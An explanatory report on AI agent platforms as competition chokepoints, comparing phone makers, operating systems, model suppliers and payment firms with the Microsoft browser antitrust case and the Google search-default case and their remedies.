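# AI agent platforms as chokepoints: lessons from browsers, search defaults and app stores

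## What an agent platform is and who can block it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks for a user in other programs and services. Depending on its permissions, it can read a person's mail, compare products, fill in forms and place orders. An agent platform consists of the agent and the accounts, tools and services connected to it, and users reach other businesses through it. Most consumer products date only from 2026, but competition authorities already watch them closely because web browsers, search engines and app stores also began as convenient ways to reach other products and services and later became, to differing degrees, chokepoints. A chokepoint is a point that users and businesses cannot easily avoid, so whoever controls it can set terms. A firm that controls one is a gatekeeper.

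Chatbots are older than agents and do less. A user who asks a chatbot about dinner gets suggestions and then places the order alone. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, distinguishes agents from assistants by their autonomy. Its sector-wide opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), treats an assistant as an agent once it can set objectives, plan actions, coordinate other agents and work on outside systems with little or no help from the user. Bostoen and Krämer (2024), in *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability*, see the difference as a matter of degree. They use four measures from earlier research: how loosely the user can specify the task, how directly the software affects the world without a person in between, how far it behaves as if built to reach a goal, and how far ahead it plans. An agent that orders a meal on a five-word instruction ranks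 high on the first two measures and low on planning.

### One order, and the firms it passes through

Suppose someone picks up a phone and tells an agent to order the usual from a restaurant nearby.

A phone's maker chooses which agent comes on a new phone and which one opens when the user presses the side button. That agent is the default, the one people use unless they change a setting, and rivals have to negotiate for that position. Perplexity, a start-up, reached a deal to put its AI search assistant on Samsung phones. Bostoen and Krämer write that firms that decide what comes preinstalled have "significant power to pick winners and losers".

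The operating system controls what the agent can access on the phone. Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, while Samsung phones run Google's Android. The agent needs the phone's location to choose between the home and office address, and it has to keep running in the background to follow the delivery. If the operating system's owner reserves such access for its own agent, an outside agent may work only while its app is open on the screen. Some providers move the work off the phone. OpenAI gives each of its Dots agents a separate cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). This puts many steps outside the phone operating system's control, though the user still needs a device to give the instruction.

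Next the agent must work out what "the usual" means from earlier conversations, receipts in the mail or the restaurant app's order history. The agent's provider decides which records it keeps and which services it connects. The power this gives the provider depends partly on how the request is worded. One respondent told the Autorité that users must name an outside app before the chatbot will use it, but that the model picks the merchant and the offer when it recommends products. The provider therefore has much more discretion over a request for "something similar, but cheaper" than over an order for the usual.

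The provider may not own the model that interprets the request. If it rents one through a programming interface, the supplier controls its price, quality and update schedule, and often competes with the provider. Some suppliers contractually forbid customers from using the model's output to develop rival models. The Autorité considers this dependence weaker where the provider runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, but doubts that such models will always be good enough. Governments can also intervene. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, and lifted the restriction some weeks later. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy report from Vanderbilt University, recommends that model suppliers serve outside applications on neutral terms, much as net neutrality rules would bind broadband companies.

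The agent can use the restaurant's website through a browser, as a person would. The browser's maker then decides what outside software may read and click. Anthropic offers its Claude agent as an extension in Google's Chrome. OpenAI had its own browser, Atlas, but planned to discontinue it in August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*.

The restaurant app can offer a more reliable connection. Many services now use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic developed and later placed with a foundation. Under it, a service runs a server and chooses which functions an agent may call. A restaurant app could let agents read the menu but not place orders. It could also refuse agents altogether, as Amazon tried to do when it sued to keep Perplexity's agents off its shopping site (FitzGerald, 2026, *The Corner Newsletter*).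 An agent might get around such a refusal by phoning the restaurant. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), a machine-written digest of an Axios story, lists phone calls among the abilities of Instinct, a start-up's agent.

The payment firm is the last party that can block an agent, because it has to accept an instruction from software instead of a tap by the cardholder. It can decline, ask the person to approve each purchase, or limit the amounts. In July 2026 the Autorité found no provider able to complete a whole purchase for a French user. The agents sent the user to the merchant's site to confirm and pay. In the United States, American Express had begun to introduce tools for completing the whole purchase.

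Only some of these firms hold chokepoints. How much a refusal matters for competition depends on how much it closes off and how hard it is to get around. A user whose agent is refused by one restaurant loses only that restaurant, but if the operating system refuses, the agent loses a whole class of tasks on that phone, and the user has to buy another phone to get around it.

### A gatekeeper that needs other gatekeepers

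A firm can hold power at one step and lack it at the next. OpenAI lets businesses place small apps inside ChatGPT. Spotify and Booking.com have done so, and a user can now start a song without leaving the conversation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* describes a wider plan to bundle agents, coding tools and third-party services into a single "super app". If enough customers reach Booking.com through ChatGPT, OpenAI will be able to set terms for Booking.com. But OpenAI doesn't control either of the two main phone operating systems or a messaging service on the scale of WhatsApp.

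Meta, for example, adopted conditions that excluded competing AI assistants from WhatsApp, which it owns. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the conditions in December 2025. On June 9, 2026, the European Commission imposed interim measures to preserve rivals' access, describing WhatsApp as an essential entry point for assistants to reach European consumers. Meta in turn has to offer its own agent on phones that run Apple's or Google's software. Apple controls the iPhone and its operating system but relies on Google's Gemini models for the new version of its assistant, Siri.

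Competition policy has several terms for what firms in these positions can do. Tying means supplying one product only together with another, such as licensing an app store only to phone makers that also install the licensor's agent. Self-preferencing means that a platform treats its own products better than rivals' products. For example, an agent provider with a delivery business might always list that business first. Foreclosure means closing off enough customers or distribution that rivals cannot compete effectively. Preinstallation deals might do this if they cover most phones, but a deal for one phone model is unlikely to.

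Switching costs are what a user gives up by leaving an agent: its record of past conversations, saved instructions and connections to other accounts. Network effects arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. The Autorité sees indirect network effects among agents, because a large user base attracts developers and merchants whose services make the agent more useful. It sees no direct ones, since one person's ChatGPT doesn't immediately improve when another person signs up.

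### Proof in court and standing duties

Neither US nor EU law has a special regime for agent platforms, and the two take different approaches. In the US, Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it unlawful to monopolize a market or attempt to do so. The government or a private company suing for monopolization must prove in court that the defendant has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals, not merely by offering a better product. Being large and charging high prices are both lawful. Courts normally order lasting changes in conduct only after finding liability, which can take years.

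The EU has a comparable prohibition on abuse of a dominant position. In 2022 it added the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places standing duties on designated gatekeepers without proof of harm in each case. The law lists ten kinds of "core platform service", among them search engines, operating systems, browsers and virtual assistants. It presumes a firm to be a gatekeeper for one of them if the firm meets three tests:

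- yearly revenue in the EU of €7.5 billion or more for three financial years running, or an average market value of €75 billion or more in the latest year, with the same service on offer in three or more member states;
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users of the service in the EU;
- user numbers at that level in each of the last three financial years.

As of July 17, 2026, the Commission had designated no AI service under the DMA, but it had designated three operating systems that agents run on: Android, Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows. Android's designation allowed the Commission to decide what access Android must give to rival assistants.

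It is less clear whether an agent could itself qualify. Bostoen and Krämer, whose paper had support or input from Meta, Qualcomm and two regulators, found "virtual assistant" the closest category. Its wording is broad enough, but they thought lawmakers had voice assistants like Amazon's Alexa in mind, partly because the law counts developers who make their software accessible through the assistant as business users. That part of the definition fitted badly in 2024, when OpenAI had just dropped its plug-ins, but it fits better now that ChatGPT has apps inside it. Time remains an obstacle, since OpenAI reported passing 45 million EU users only in October 2025, and did so under a different law. The Commission can act sooner by opening a market investigation and naming an "emerging" gatekeeper, to which it may apply selected duties.

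### The market in 2026

Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, lists Muse, Dots, Duet, Spark, Copilot and Grok Bot as the new mass-market agents and dates the wave of releases to the middle of the year. Muse belongs to Meta, Copilot to Microsoft and Grok Bot to xAI. OpenAI launched Dots on September 29 for subscribers to two of its paid plans (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Take on Meta Muse and Grok Bot*). The start-ups Instinct and Town had won early admirers while the large companies were still preparing, according to Siegler (2026) in *The AI Assistant Wars*.

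Regulators and critics are most likely to quote the French opinion's figure that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. The data come from Sensor Tower, a market research company. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* breaks the total down into 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

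Sensor Tower (2026) bases these shares on unique users across mobile apps and the web, so a person who asks one question a month counts as much as one who delegates a full day's work. By time spent in assistant apps, ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek led in early 2026, with nearly 90% between them. In February, Fortune (2026) reported another count of app use that put xAI's Grok at 15.2%. User counts also don't measure revenue, and they probably miss much of the use of assistants inside other products, such as Copilot in Word or Meta AI in WhatsApp.

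The Autorité counts chatbots as agents, and its figure predates Dots and most of the other products on Colville's list. The figure shows which firms had the users when agents arrived, but it does not measure who controls purchases or bookings made by agents. The authority also did not set out to establish dominance in the legal sense. Three firms' combined share is not a monopoly, and US courts seldom find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of a market. On this measure, ChatGPT's share fell below half in March 2026.

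The Autorité's distinction between barriers to entry and barriers to expansion may stay useful for longer than the percentage. Entry is fairly easy because a newcomer can rent or download a model; even Amazon and Apple build partly on other firms' models. Expansion is hard because a growing provider must find users, obtain good data, persuade people to leave an agent that already holds their history, and pay computing costs that rise with every task. Everyone who answered the authority's consultation stressed access to users. Owners of operating systems, office software and messaging services have a head start there, but it may not be decisive, since OpenAI and Anthropic both became large without owning such products.

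Colville fears that a few providers will nonetheless come to charge merchants heavy commissions, sell favorable answers to advertisers, and use what their agents learn about people to set the price each will pay, but accepts that these risks are lower where users can easily leave. ICLE, in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, also takes the incumbents' power seriously, but warns that laws written around today's large platforms may soon be out of date. Much of the disagreement depends on whether control of agents creates enough market power, and enough surveillance of the people who use them, to justify new rules. The earlier cases and the first evidence on agents can help to answer that question.

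## Building the product into the operating system: Microsoft's browser case and today's assistants

In May 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft over how it had promoted its web browser, Internet Explorer. Microsoft had built the browser into Windows, which held more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. The case is the closest American precedent for how Microsoft and Google now add AI agents to operating systems, browsers and office software that people already use.

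### Why a browser threatened Windows

The start-up Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994. Within four months, three-quarters of internet users had adopted it, according to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026). Microsoft worried about what programmers might do with Navigator, even though it was not an operating system and could not replace Windows.

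An operating system offers developers ready-made routines, such as one that draws a box on the screen. Programs call these routines through application programming interfaces (APIs). Each operating system has different APIs, so a developer has to spend money rewriting a Windows program before it will run on another system. Developers therefore preferred to write for the system with the most users, and users preferred the system with the most programs. The courts called this loop the "applications barrier to entry", and it protected Windows even from a better operating system. Windows had more than 70,000 programs, while IBM's rival OS/2 had about 2,500 at its peak.

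Middleware is software between the operating system and applications that developers can build on instead of the operating system. Netscape's Navigator and Sun Microsystems' Java both had their own APIs and ran on several operating systems. Java was a set of technologies that included a "virtual machine", which translated programs into instructions for the underlying system. In May 1995 Netscape agreed to ship Java with every copy of Navigator. If developers could one day write whole programs for Navigator and Java, those programs would run on any computer that had both, and buyers could choose an operating system on price and quality alone. *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, relies on this theory.

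That day was still years off, and the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that neither product yet had enough APIs to support popular applications. Microsoft's managers still took the threat seriously. In an April 1996 memo that the US Department of Justice put before the court, Brad Chase called the browser "a no revenue product" but told colleagues to worry about its market share. Without a large base of browser users, he wrote, the industry would ignore Microsoft's standards.

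### How Microsoft held Navigator back

Browser makers had two cheap ways to reach new users, and Microsoft pursued both. PC makers could install a browser before sale, and internet providers could include one in the software they gave subscribers.

Microsoft's Windows licenses forbade PC makers to remove icons or Start menu entries, to change what a buyer saw when first starting the machine, or to alter the desktop in ways that promoted other brands. The licenses did not ban Navigator, but they made it expensive to include, because Internet Explorer's icon had to stay and a novice who saw two browser icons might call the PC maker's support line. Many makers therefore left Navigator out. Hewlett-Packard complained to Microsoft in March 1997 that it would have changed suppliers if it had had another choice.

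Microsoft also changed Windows itself. In Windows 98 it took Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could uninstall, and it put browser code in the same files as operating system code, so that deleting those files would cripple Windows. In some situations Windows 98 opened Internet Explorer even if the user had chosen another default browser.

Microsoft gave internet providers its browser for free and paid them to move customers to it. It also gave the most important providers a place on the Windows desktop. In return, they promoted Internet Explorer exclusively and kept Navigator below a set share of the software they shipped, typically 25%. AOL, the largest, agreed to supply other browsers to no more than 15% of its subscribers. Fourteen of North America's top fifteen providers signed exclusive deals. Dozens of software developers agreed to make Internet Explorer the default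 in their programs in exchange for technical help and early copies of Windows.

Apple was in poor financial shape in 1997 and needed Microsoft to keep making Office for the Mac. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce the cancellation of Mac Office. Within a month Apple had agreed to make Internet Explorer the Mac's default browser, and Microsoft had agreed to keep Mac Office up to date for at least five years. Intel had built a fast Java virtual machine that followed Sun's cross-platform standard. It stopped helping Sun after Microsoft threatened to withhold support for Intel's technologies and considered backing a technology from Intel's competitor AMD. Microsoft also gave Java developers tools that produced Windows-only programs, while leading them to believe that the programs would run anywhere.

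By Microsoft's own estimates, Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from around 5% to 36%. By August 1998 each had just under half, according to a company that logged which browsers loaded its web advertisements. Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, offered a survey in which Navigator's share held steady during 1997, but Judge Jackson gave it no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions.

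In his findings of fact, Jackson attributed only part of the change to exclusion (US Department of Justice, 2006). Internet Explorer had roughly caught up in quality by late 1996, and Jackson thought supplying it free with Windows had helped too. But its gains sped up months before Microsoft released a version that won many head-to-head reviews, and Microsoft's researchers reported that customers saw little reason to switch. Jackson concluded that Internet Explorer would not have overtaken Navigator in three years without the limits on PC makers and the other measures. Microsoft replied by quoting a different finding, that a free browser in Windows had made the public more familiar with the internet and lowered its cost.

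These findings matter for today's assistants because Jackson treated the mere presence of Internet Explorer in Windows as one of the less harmful parts of Microsoft's campaign against Navigator. PC makers could still add Navigator. Microsoft's restrictions on removing Internet Explorer and featuring Navigator did more damage.

### The appeals court's test

The appeals court heard the case with seven judges and ruled unanimously in June 2001. It agreed that Microsoft had monopoly power in PC operating systems, and then examined each of Microsoft's acts in four steps:

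1. The plaintiff must prove that the act harmed competition, and through it consumers. Harm to a competitor is not enough.
2. The monopolist may answer that the act had a genuine benefit, such as greater efficiency or a better product.
3. The plaintiff may rebut that answer.
4. If the answer stands, the plaintiff must prove that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Intent matters only because it helps show an act's likely effect. The harm in this case was in the market for operating systems. With fewer people using Navigator, developers had less reason to write software for it, and Windows remained protected from competition. The results were mixed.

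| What Microsoft did | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped PC makers from removing icons, changing the first start-up or promoting rivals on the desktop | Unlawful | Copyright in Windows is no excuse for excluding rivals |
| Stopped PC makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop | Lawful | Replacement would drastically alter Microsoft's work, and the ban had little effect on competition |
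| Blocked removal of Internet Explorer and mixed its code with Windows code | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no specific benefit |
| Sometimes overrode the user's default browser | No liability | Microsoft gave technical reasons, and the plaintiffs did not rebut them |
| Gave the browser away and paid providers to adopt it | Lawful | Even a monopolist may offer a good price, short of predatory pricing |
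| Made exclusive deals with internet providers, software developers and Apple | Unlawful | The deals closed important channels and had no competitive benefit |
| Made promotional deals with website publishers | No liability | The evidence showed no substantial effect on Navigator |
| Built a Java virtual machine incompatible with Sun's | Lawful | It ran Java programs faster on Windows |
| Deceived Java developers and threatened Intel | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no competitive benefit |

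Microsoft objected that nobody had shown that Navigator or Java would have broken the Windows monopoly. The court accepted that nobody could show this, but held that in a government suit to stop the conduct, it was enough that they were real, if early, threats and that excluding such threats could reasonably help to preserve a monopoly. A stricter rule would encourage monopolists to crush newcomers before anyone could tell what they might become. This part of the ruling may matter most for agents, since a plaintiff would not need to wait until an agent had become a full substitute for an operating system.

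The court also reversed Jackson's finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers, because the plaintiffs had neither defined a browser market nor shown what would keep new browser makers out of it. A similar claim about AI agents would need the same proof, and the Autorité's view that entry is fairly easy would make barriers to entry harder to prove.

Jackson had also ruled that Microsoft illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that restrain trade. For most products, tying is automatically illegal if the seller has market power in one product, makes buyers take a separate product with it, and affects a substantial amount of trade. Courts decide whether the products are separate largely by asking whether people have wanted to buy them separately. The appeals court thought this test was unfair to new combinations. The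 first carmaker to build in a starter motor would have failed it, because until then people had bought starter motors on their own. The court therefore sent the claim back to be judged under the rule of reason, which weighs a practice's harms against its benefits. Microsoft settled before any court had done that weighing, so the case ended without a final ruling on whether the bundle was an illegal tie.

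The court limited this more lenient approach to software whose main purpose is to serve as a platform for other companies' programs. An agent built into Windows would seem to qualify. Word and Excel are mainly tools that people use directly, so Microsoft might find it harder to claim the same treatment for an agent built into them.

In June 2000 Jackson had ordered Microsoft to split in two, with Windows in one company and Office, Internet Explorer and the rest in another. The appeals court threw the order out because Jackson had refused to hold a hearing on the remedy, although Microsoft had named 23 witnesses, and had explained the order in only four paragraphs. The appeals court had also set aside much of the liability ruling behind the order. It assigned a different judge because Jackson had given secret interviews to reporters during the case, though it found no evidence of actual bias.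 It added that courts have mostly broken up companies formed by mergers, and that such a drastic remedy needs clearer proof that the misconduct preserved the monopoly.

### The settlement, and whether it made room for Google

The federal government, nine states and Microsoft settled instead. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) regulated Microsoft's conduct without breaking up the company. PC makers gained the right to install rival middleware, put its icons on the desktop and have it start automatically where Microsoft's own equivalent would have done so. Microsoft could not retaliate against PC makers, and had to license Windows to the large ones on uniform terms at published prices. It could no longer pay companies to distribute its platform software exclusively. Users and PC makers could hide Microsoft's middleware and choose another default. Windows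 had to wait 14 days and then ask the user before rearranging icons that a PC maker had set up.

Microsoft also had to disclose the APIs that its own middleware used to work with Windows, and to license the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with Microsoft's servers. The US Department of Justice hoped that this would let other companies develop middleware that competed directly with Microsoft's. A committee of three software experts helped monitor compliance.

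The duties had limits. Microsoft could withhold details that would compromise security systems, and could open its own program if a rival's lacked a necessary technical feature. It could charge reasonable royalties for the information and did not have to remove any code from Windows, according to CRN's *Highlights From The Microsoft-DOJ Ruling*. States that rejected the settlement had asked for a version of Windows without the added middleware. They also wanted the remedy to cover handheld devices and web services, but the new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, refused, according to eWeek's *Judge Goes Easy on Microsoft*. The federal judgment was modified in 2006, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) is a draft of further changes. The EU later went further on defaults by making Microsoft show users a choice of browsers.

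People often credit the case with making room for Google. After Navigator declined, most people reached Google's search engine through Internet Explorer. Microsoft had its own search engine to promote and might have pushed Google aside with the methods it had used on Netscape. But the settlement barred it from punishing PC makers for installing rival browsers and let government inspectors read its source code and emails. The dates are compatible with this account, since Firefox appeared in 2004 and Google's Chrome, released in 2008, overtook Internet Explorer around 2012.

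But the duties themselves do little to explain Google's rise. Google Search was a web service that didn't need a place on the desktop, and Google's next major source of users was the phone. Kollar-Kotelly had left both web services and handheld devices out of the remedy. Chrome's success can also be explained without a court order. Budd (2025), in *The New Browser War*, notes that Internet Explorer had stagnated and that Chrome was faster, but gives most weight to people's existing habit of starting their time online at Google. Chrome then let them search from the address bar.

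If the case helped Google, it probably did so by making Microsoft more cautious. That is hard to test because nobody knows what Microsoft would otherwise have done. The appeals court faced the same uncertainty about Netscape and resolved it against Microsoft, because Microsoft's own conduct had created the doubt. That is a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't show that the remedy worked. The case is a sound precedent on which conduct is unlawful, but it offers little evidence about whether remedies of this kind restore competition.

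### Copilot, Gemini and the AI browsers

Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant into Windows, Office and the programming service GitHub. Google has put Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its Workspace office software. Colville, whose employer, the Open Markets Institute, campaigns against concentrated corporate power, lists 29 Google products around Gemini and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot. The list marks whether each product steers users to the company's own services, shares data or has special links with them, or does both. The totals call for some caution because the chart's key also has a label for products that do neither, and Docs, Sheets and Slides count as three. They indicate how many places each company has to offer its assistant, but not whether it has tied the assistant to any of them in the legal sense or whether rivals have lost users as a result.

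The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is conducting the most advanced inquiry into these links, an investigation of Microsoft's business software. In October 2026, five months into the investigation, the CMA took the view that Microsoft gains a considerable advantage from integrating its products. It was considering measures that could affect Copilot, the security product Defender and the way Microsoft packages its offers (Claessens (2026), *Office, Defender, Copilot… Microsoft dans le viseur du Royaume-Uni pour ses logiciels*). The CMA is also concerned that customers find it too hard to switch (Woollacott (2026), *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). At the end of the investigation, it could give Microsoft "strategic market status" (Hale (2026), *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog over alleged dominance*),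 a designation that lets the CMA set rules for one company's conduct. As under the DMA, the regulator would not first have to prove that Microsoft had broken the law.

In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price (Corbeels, 2026, *CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing Disclosure*). In a separate investigation, the CMA is examining whether Microsoft misled subscribers by obscuring a cheaper "Classic" plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). This is not a tying case, but the same facts would matter in one. In the browser case, the appeals court asked whether Windows with Internet Explorer cost more than Windows alone would have, and the evidence conflicted. With Copilot, the price increase is clear. But a cheaper plan without the assistant is a good defense against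 a tying claim because it gives buyers a choice. The strength of that defense depends on whether subscribers knew the plan existed.

In 2025, OpenAI and Perplexity tried to get around the incumbents' software by releasing their own browsers, ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. Each has a built-in assistant that can read the page on the screen and, when asked, click and type for the user. According to Budd, AI companies want to be where people begin online, as Google is with Chrome. A browser also lets an agent use websites that offer it no special connection, though a site's owner may object, as Amazon did to Comet. But both browsers are built on Chromium, the open-source code under Chrome, so they still depend on software that Google largely maintains. OpenAI decided to drop Atlas less than a year after launching it. Releasing a browser quickly is evidently easier for an AI company than persuading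 people to leave the one they have.

### How far the comparison holds

An agent can be middleware in the same sense that Navigator and Java were in the 1990s. A developer writes a ChatGPT app or a Model Context Protocol server once, and people can use it from a Windows PC, a Mac or a phone. If enough services work this way, the choice of operating system will matter less, as it would have if Navigator and Java had matured. That prospect gives the owner of an operating system the same motive Microsoft had in 1995, to protect its operating system from middleware.

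Google and Microsoft also start from a stronger position with agents than Microsoft did with browsers. Microsoft had almost no browser users when Navigator held over 80% of the market, and it had to build a competitive product quickly. Both companies already have agents and can invite developers to build for them. If developers accept, the company that owns the operating system will also own the layer that might have freed them from it. A built-in agent can also earn subscription fees, whereas Internet Explorer earned nothing and mainly protected Windows.

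Today's challengers can reach users more easily than Netscape could. Netscape suffered because the alternatives to preinstallation were slow downloads and disks in the mail. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release without being preinstalled on Windows, and in May 2026 it still led Gemini by a wide margin in Sensor Tower's user count, despite Google's efforts to integrate its assistant. Chan and colleagues, economists at the consulting firm Bates White, add that consumers commonly use several AI products for different tasks, whereas most people in the 1990s settled on one browser. This makes it less likely that one company will take the whole market. It applies less to businesses, which build an assistant into their procedures and train staff to use it, and may also apply less to consumers once an agent holds years of their mail and instructions.

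Running costs are the largest difference. Once Netscape had written Navigator, each extra copy cost next to nothing. An agent uses computing power and electricity every time it works, and a long task can run for hours. Chan and colleagues argue that this favors companies that own their infrastructure or can pay for the agent out of other profits. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic buy much of their computing from outside suppliers, and two of the three largest cloud companies, Google and Microsoft, also compete with them for users. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favor its own AI products through price, access to computing power or bundling.

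High running costs also make Microsoft's old strategy more expensive to repeat. Giving Internet Explorer to every Windows user cost little, but the cost of giving them all a capable agent would rise with use. That may be one reason Microsoft raised its prices when it added Copilot. It could also change the legal position of a company that gives its agent away. The appeals court saw nothing wrong with a free browser, and the plaintiffs had by then dropped the argument that the price was predatory, meaning below cost and intended to drive out rivals. That argument would be easier to begin against a company that loses money on every task its agent performs, though the plaintiff would still have to show how the company expected to recover its losses.

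## Paying to be the default: the Google search case and AI assistants

Microsoft could push its browser through its own operating system, Windows. Google relied partly on other companies' products to bring people to its search engine, above all Apple's iPhone and its browser, Safari, so it paid those companies to make its search engine the default. The US Department of Justice and eleven states sued over these contracts in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington largely ruled for them in August 2024, chose remedies in September 2025 and entered a final judgment that December. The judgment covers AI apps as well as search, so it already limits the deals Google can make to put its Gemini assistant on phones.

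### What the contracts bought

People start most web searches from a few places, such as a browser's address bar or the search box on a phone's home screen. The engine preset there gets the searches of everyone who never changes it. Google paid for this position with a revenue share, a percentage of the advertising income from searches made there. It paid its partners $26.3 billion in 2021 and paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) on liability.

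Apple made Google the default search engine throughout Safari on its phones, tablets and computers. In return, Google paid Apple 36% of its revenue from those searches. Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, inadvertently disclosed the figure at the trial. Users could pick another engine in the settings, but Apple could not preset a different one for part of Safari, such as private browsing.

Makers of Android phones signed two kinds of contract with Google. One was a license for the Play Store, Google's app store, without which an Android phone is hard to sell in the United States. The license required them to preinstall Google's search box and Chrome, and Google paid them nothing for doing so. Google paid them under separate revenue share agreements. Carriers such as AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile signed these too, since they sell many phones and have a say in what comes installed. The agreements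 offered a higher percentage for devices on which Google was the only preinstalled search engine. A company could in principle enroll some phones at the lower rate and preinstall a rival on them, but nearly all the covered devices were enrolled at the higher rate.

Mozilla also made Google the default search engine in Firefox in exchange for a share of revenue. Those payments supplied most of Mozilla's income, and its dependence on them later counted in Google's favor.

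Half of all US searches went through defaults covered by these contracts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies. More than half of those came through Apple. Another 20% of US searches came through Chrome browsers that users had downloaded themselves, where Google didn't have to pay anyone. That left less than a third of US searches for which rivals could compete on easier terms. The contracts ran for several years at a time.

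### Why a rival's whole revenue may not be enough

A rival could in theory have offered Apple more. The following figures are illustrative, and only the 36% comes from the case.

| Per phone user, per year | Google | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Search advertising revenue | $100 | $30 |
| Share offered to the phone maker | 36% | 100% |
| Payment to the phone maker | $36 | $30 |

The rival earns less from the same user because advertisers bid against each other for space next to search results, and an engine with fewer users attracts fewer bidders. It also has less data for choosing which ad to show. In this example, it would have to pay 120% of its revenue to match Google. When Google pays 36%, a rival that earns less than 36 cents for every dollar Google earns can't match the payment out of search revenue, even if it has no other costs.

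Matching Google's payment gets harder for the rival if some users dislike the change. Suppose 30% of them switch back to Google by hand. The rival's revenue falls to $21 per phone user, and to match the $36 it would now need to earn about 51 cents for every dollar Google would earn from the same users. Losing the default would cost Google the $70 per phone user it earns from those who stay with the rival, so it would be worth Google's while to bid up to nearly $70.

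A rich rival might still bid more than it earns, as an investment. If the extra searches improved its results and raised its revenue to $60 per user, the deal could eventually pay for itself. But the rival would have to cover its losses until then, and Google could respond with a higher bid.

Microsoft could afford to try, and offered Apple all the revenue from its search engine, Bing. Apple refused. The refusal fits the arithmetic, but Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that no price would have been enough because Bing wasn't good enough. At the 2025 remedies hearing, he again said that Apple had to choose what was best for its customers, and that this was still Google.

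The two explanations are hard to separate because a search engine improves partly through data on what its users type and click, so Bing may have been worse in part because it lacked the defaults. Cue's testimony still matters for what a court should do. Stopping Google's payments would give rivals a real opening if money decided Apple's choice, but if quality decided it, Apple would keep Google as the default and Google would save $20 billion a year.

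### The ruling on liability

Mehta used the legal framework of the Microsoft case. He found that Google had monopoly power in two markets, general search and the text ads that appear beside search results. Its share of US searches had grown from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and was close to 95% on mobile. He accepted that Google had earned much of its position by building the best search engine, but found that the way it had kept that position was illegal.

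The contracts closed off half the market's searches to rivals, depriving them of data they needed to improve. The contracts also discouraged others from investing. Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI, left the market because it couldn't get enough distribution. Apple might have built its own engine, but launching it would have meant giving up the payments from Google. The lack of competition let Google raise the price of text ads without fear of losing advertisers.

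Google replied that its partners had picked the best product and that users could switch in a few taps. Mehta still treated the contracts as exclusive, because a search box has only one default and most people keep it. He followed the Microsoft decision in not requiring proof that a particular rival would have overtaken Google without the contracts.

Mehta did require that the threat be plausible. The plaintiffs had also accused Google of holding back Branch, a company whose technology searched inside phone apps. He rejected that claim because Branch had shown no potential to replace a general search engine, and its chief executive had described its use as quite different. An agent maker bringing a similar case would have to show that its product does some of the same things as the product it threatens.

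### What the judgment bans

The two sides agreed on very little when the case turned to remedies. Google proposed a ban on exclusive contracts for three years, while the plaintiffs wanted a long list of measures for up to ten. Mehta chose six years and started from Google's list. Google may not:

- make a license for the Play Store or any other Google app depend on the placement of Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini;
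- make payment for placing one of those products depend on placing another;
- make payment depend on keeping a product in place for more than a year;
- stop a partner from also carrying a rival search engine, browser or AI product.

A phone maker can therefore license the Play Store without taking Gemini, or accept Google's money for the search box while assigning another button to ChatGPT. Apple can set a different default search engine for private browsing. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results, because Mehta thought that ending exclusivity alone would not revive a market frozen for a decade.

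The one-year limit caused a further dispute. Google had offered yearly flexibility to browser developers but not to phone makers and carriers, whose contracts it no longer considered exclusive. Mehta answered that the length of the contracts had itself kept rivals out. His final judgment requires Google to renegotiate default deals for search and AI apps every year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). Search Engine Land's *Judge limits Google's default search deals to one year* quotes him calling this a "hard-and-fast termination requirement". A right to leave each year does little if the phone maker has no reason to use it, whereas a contract that ends gives competitors a date on which to bid.

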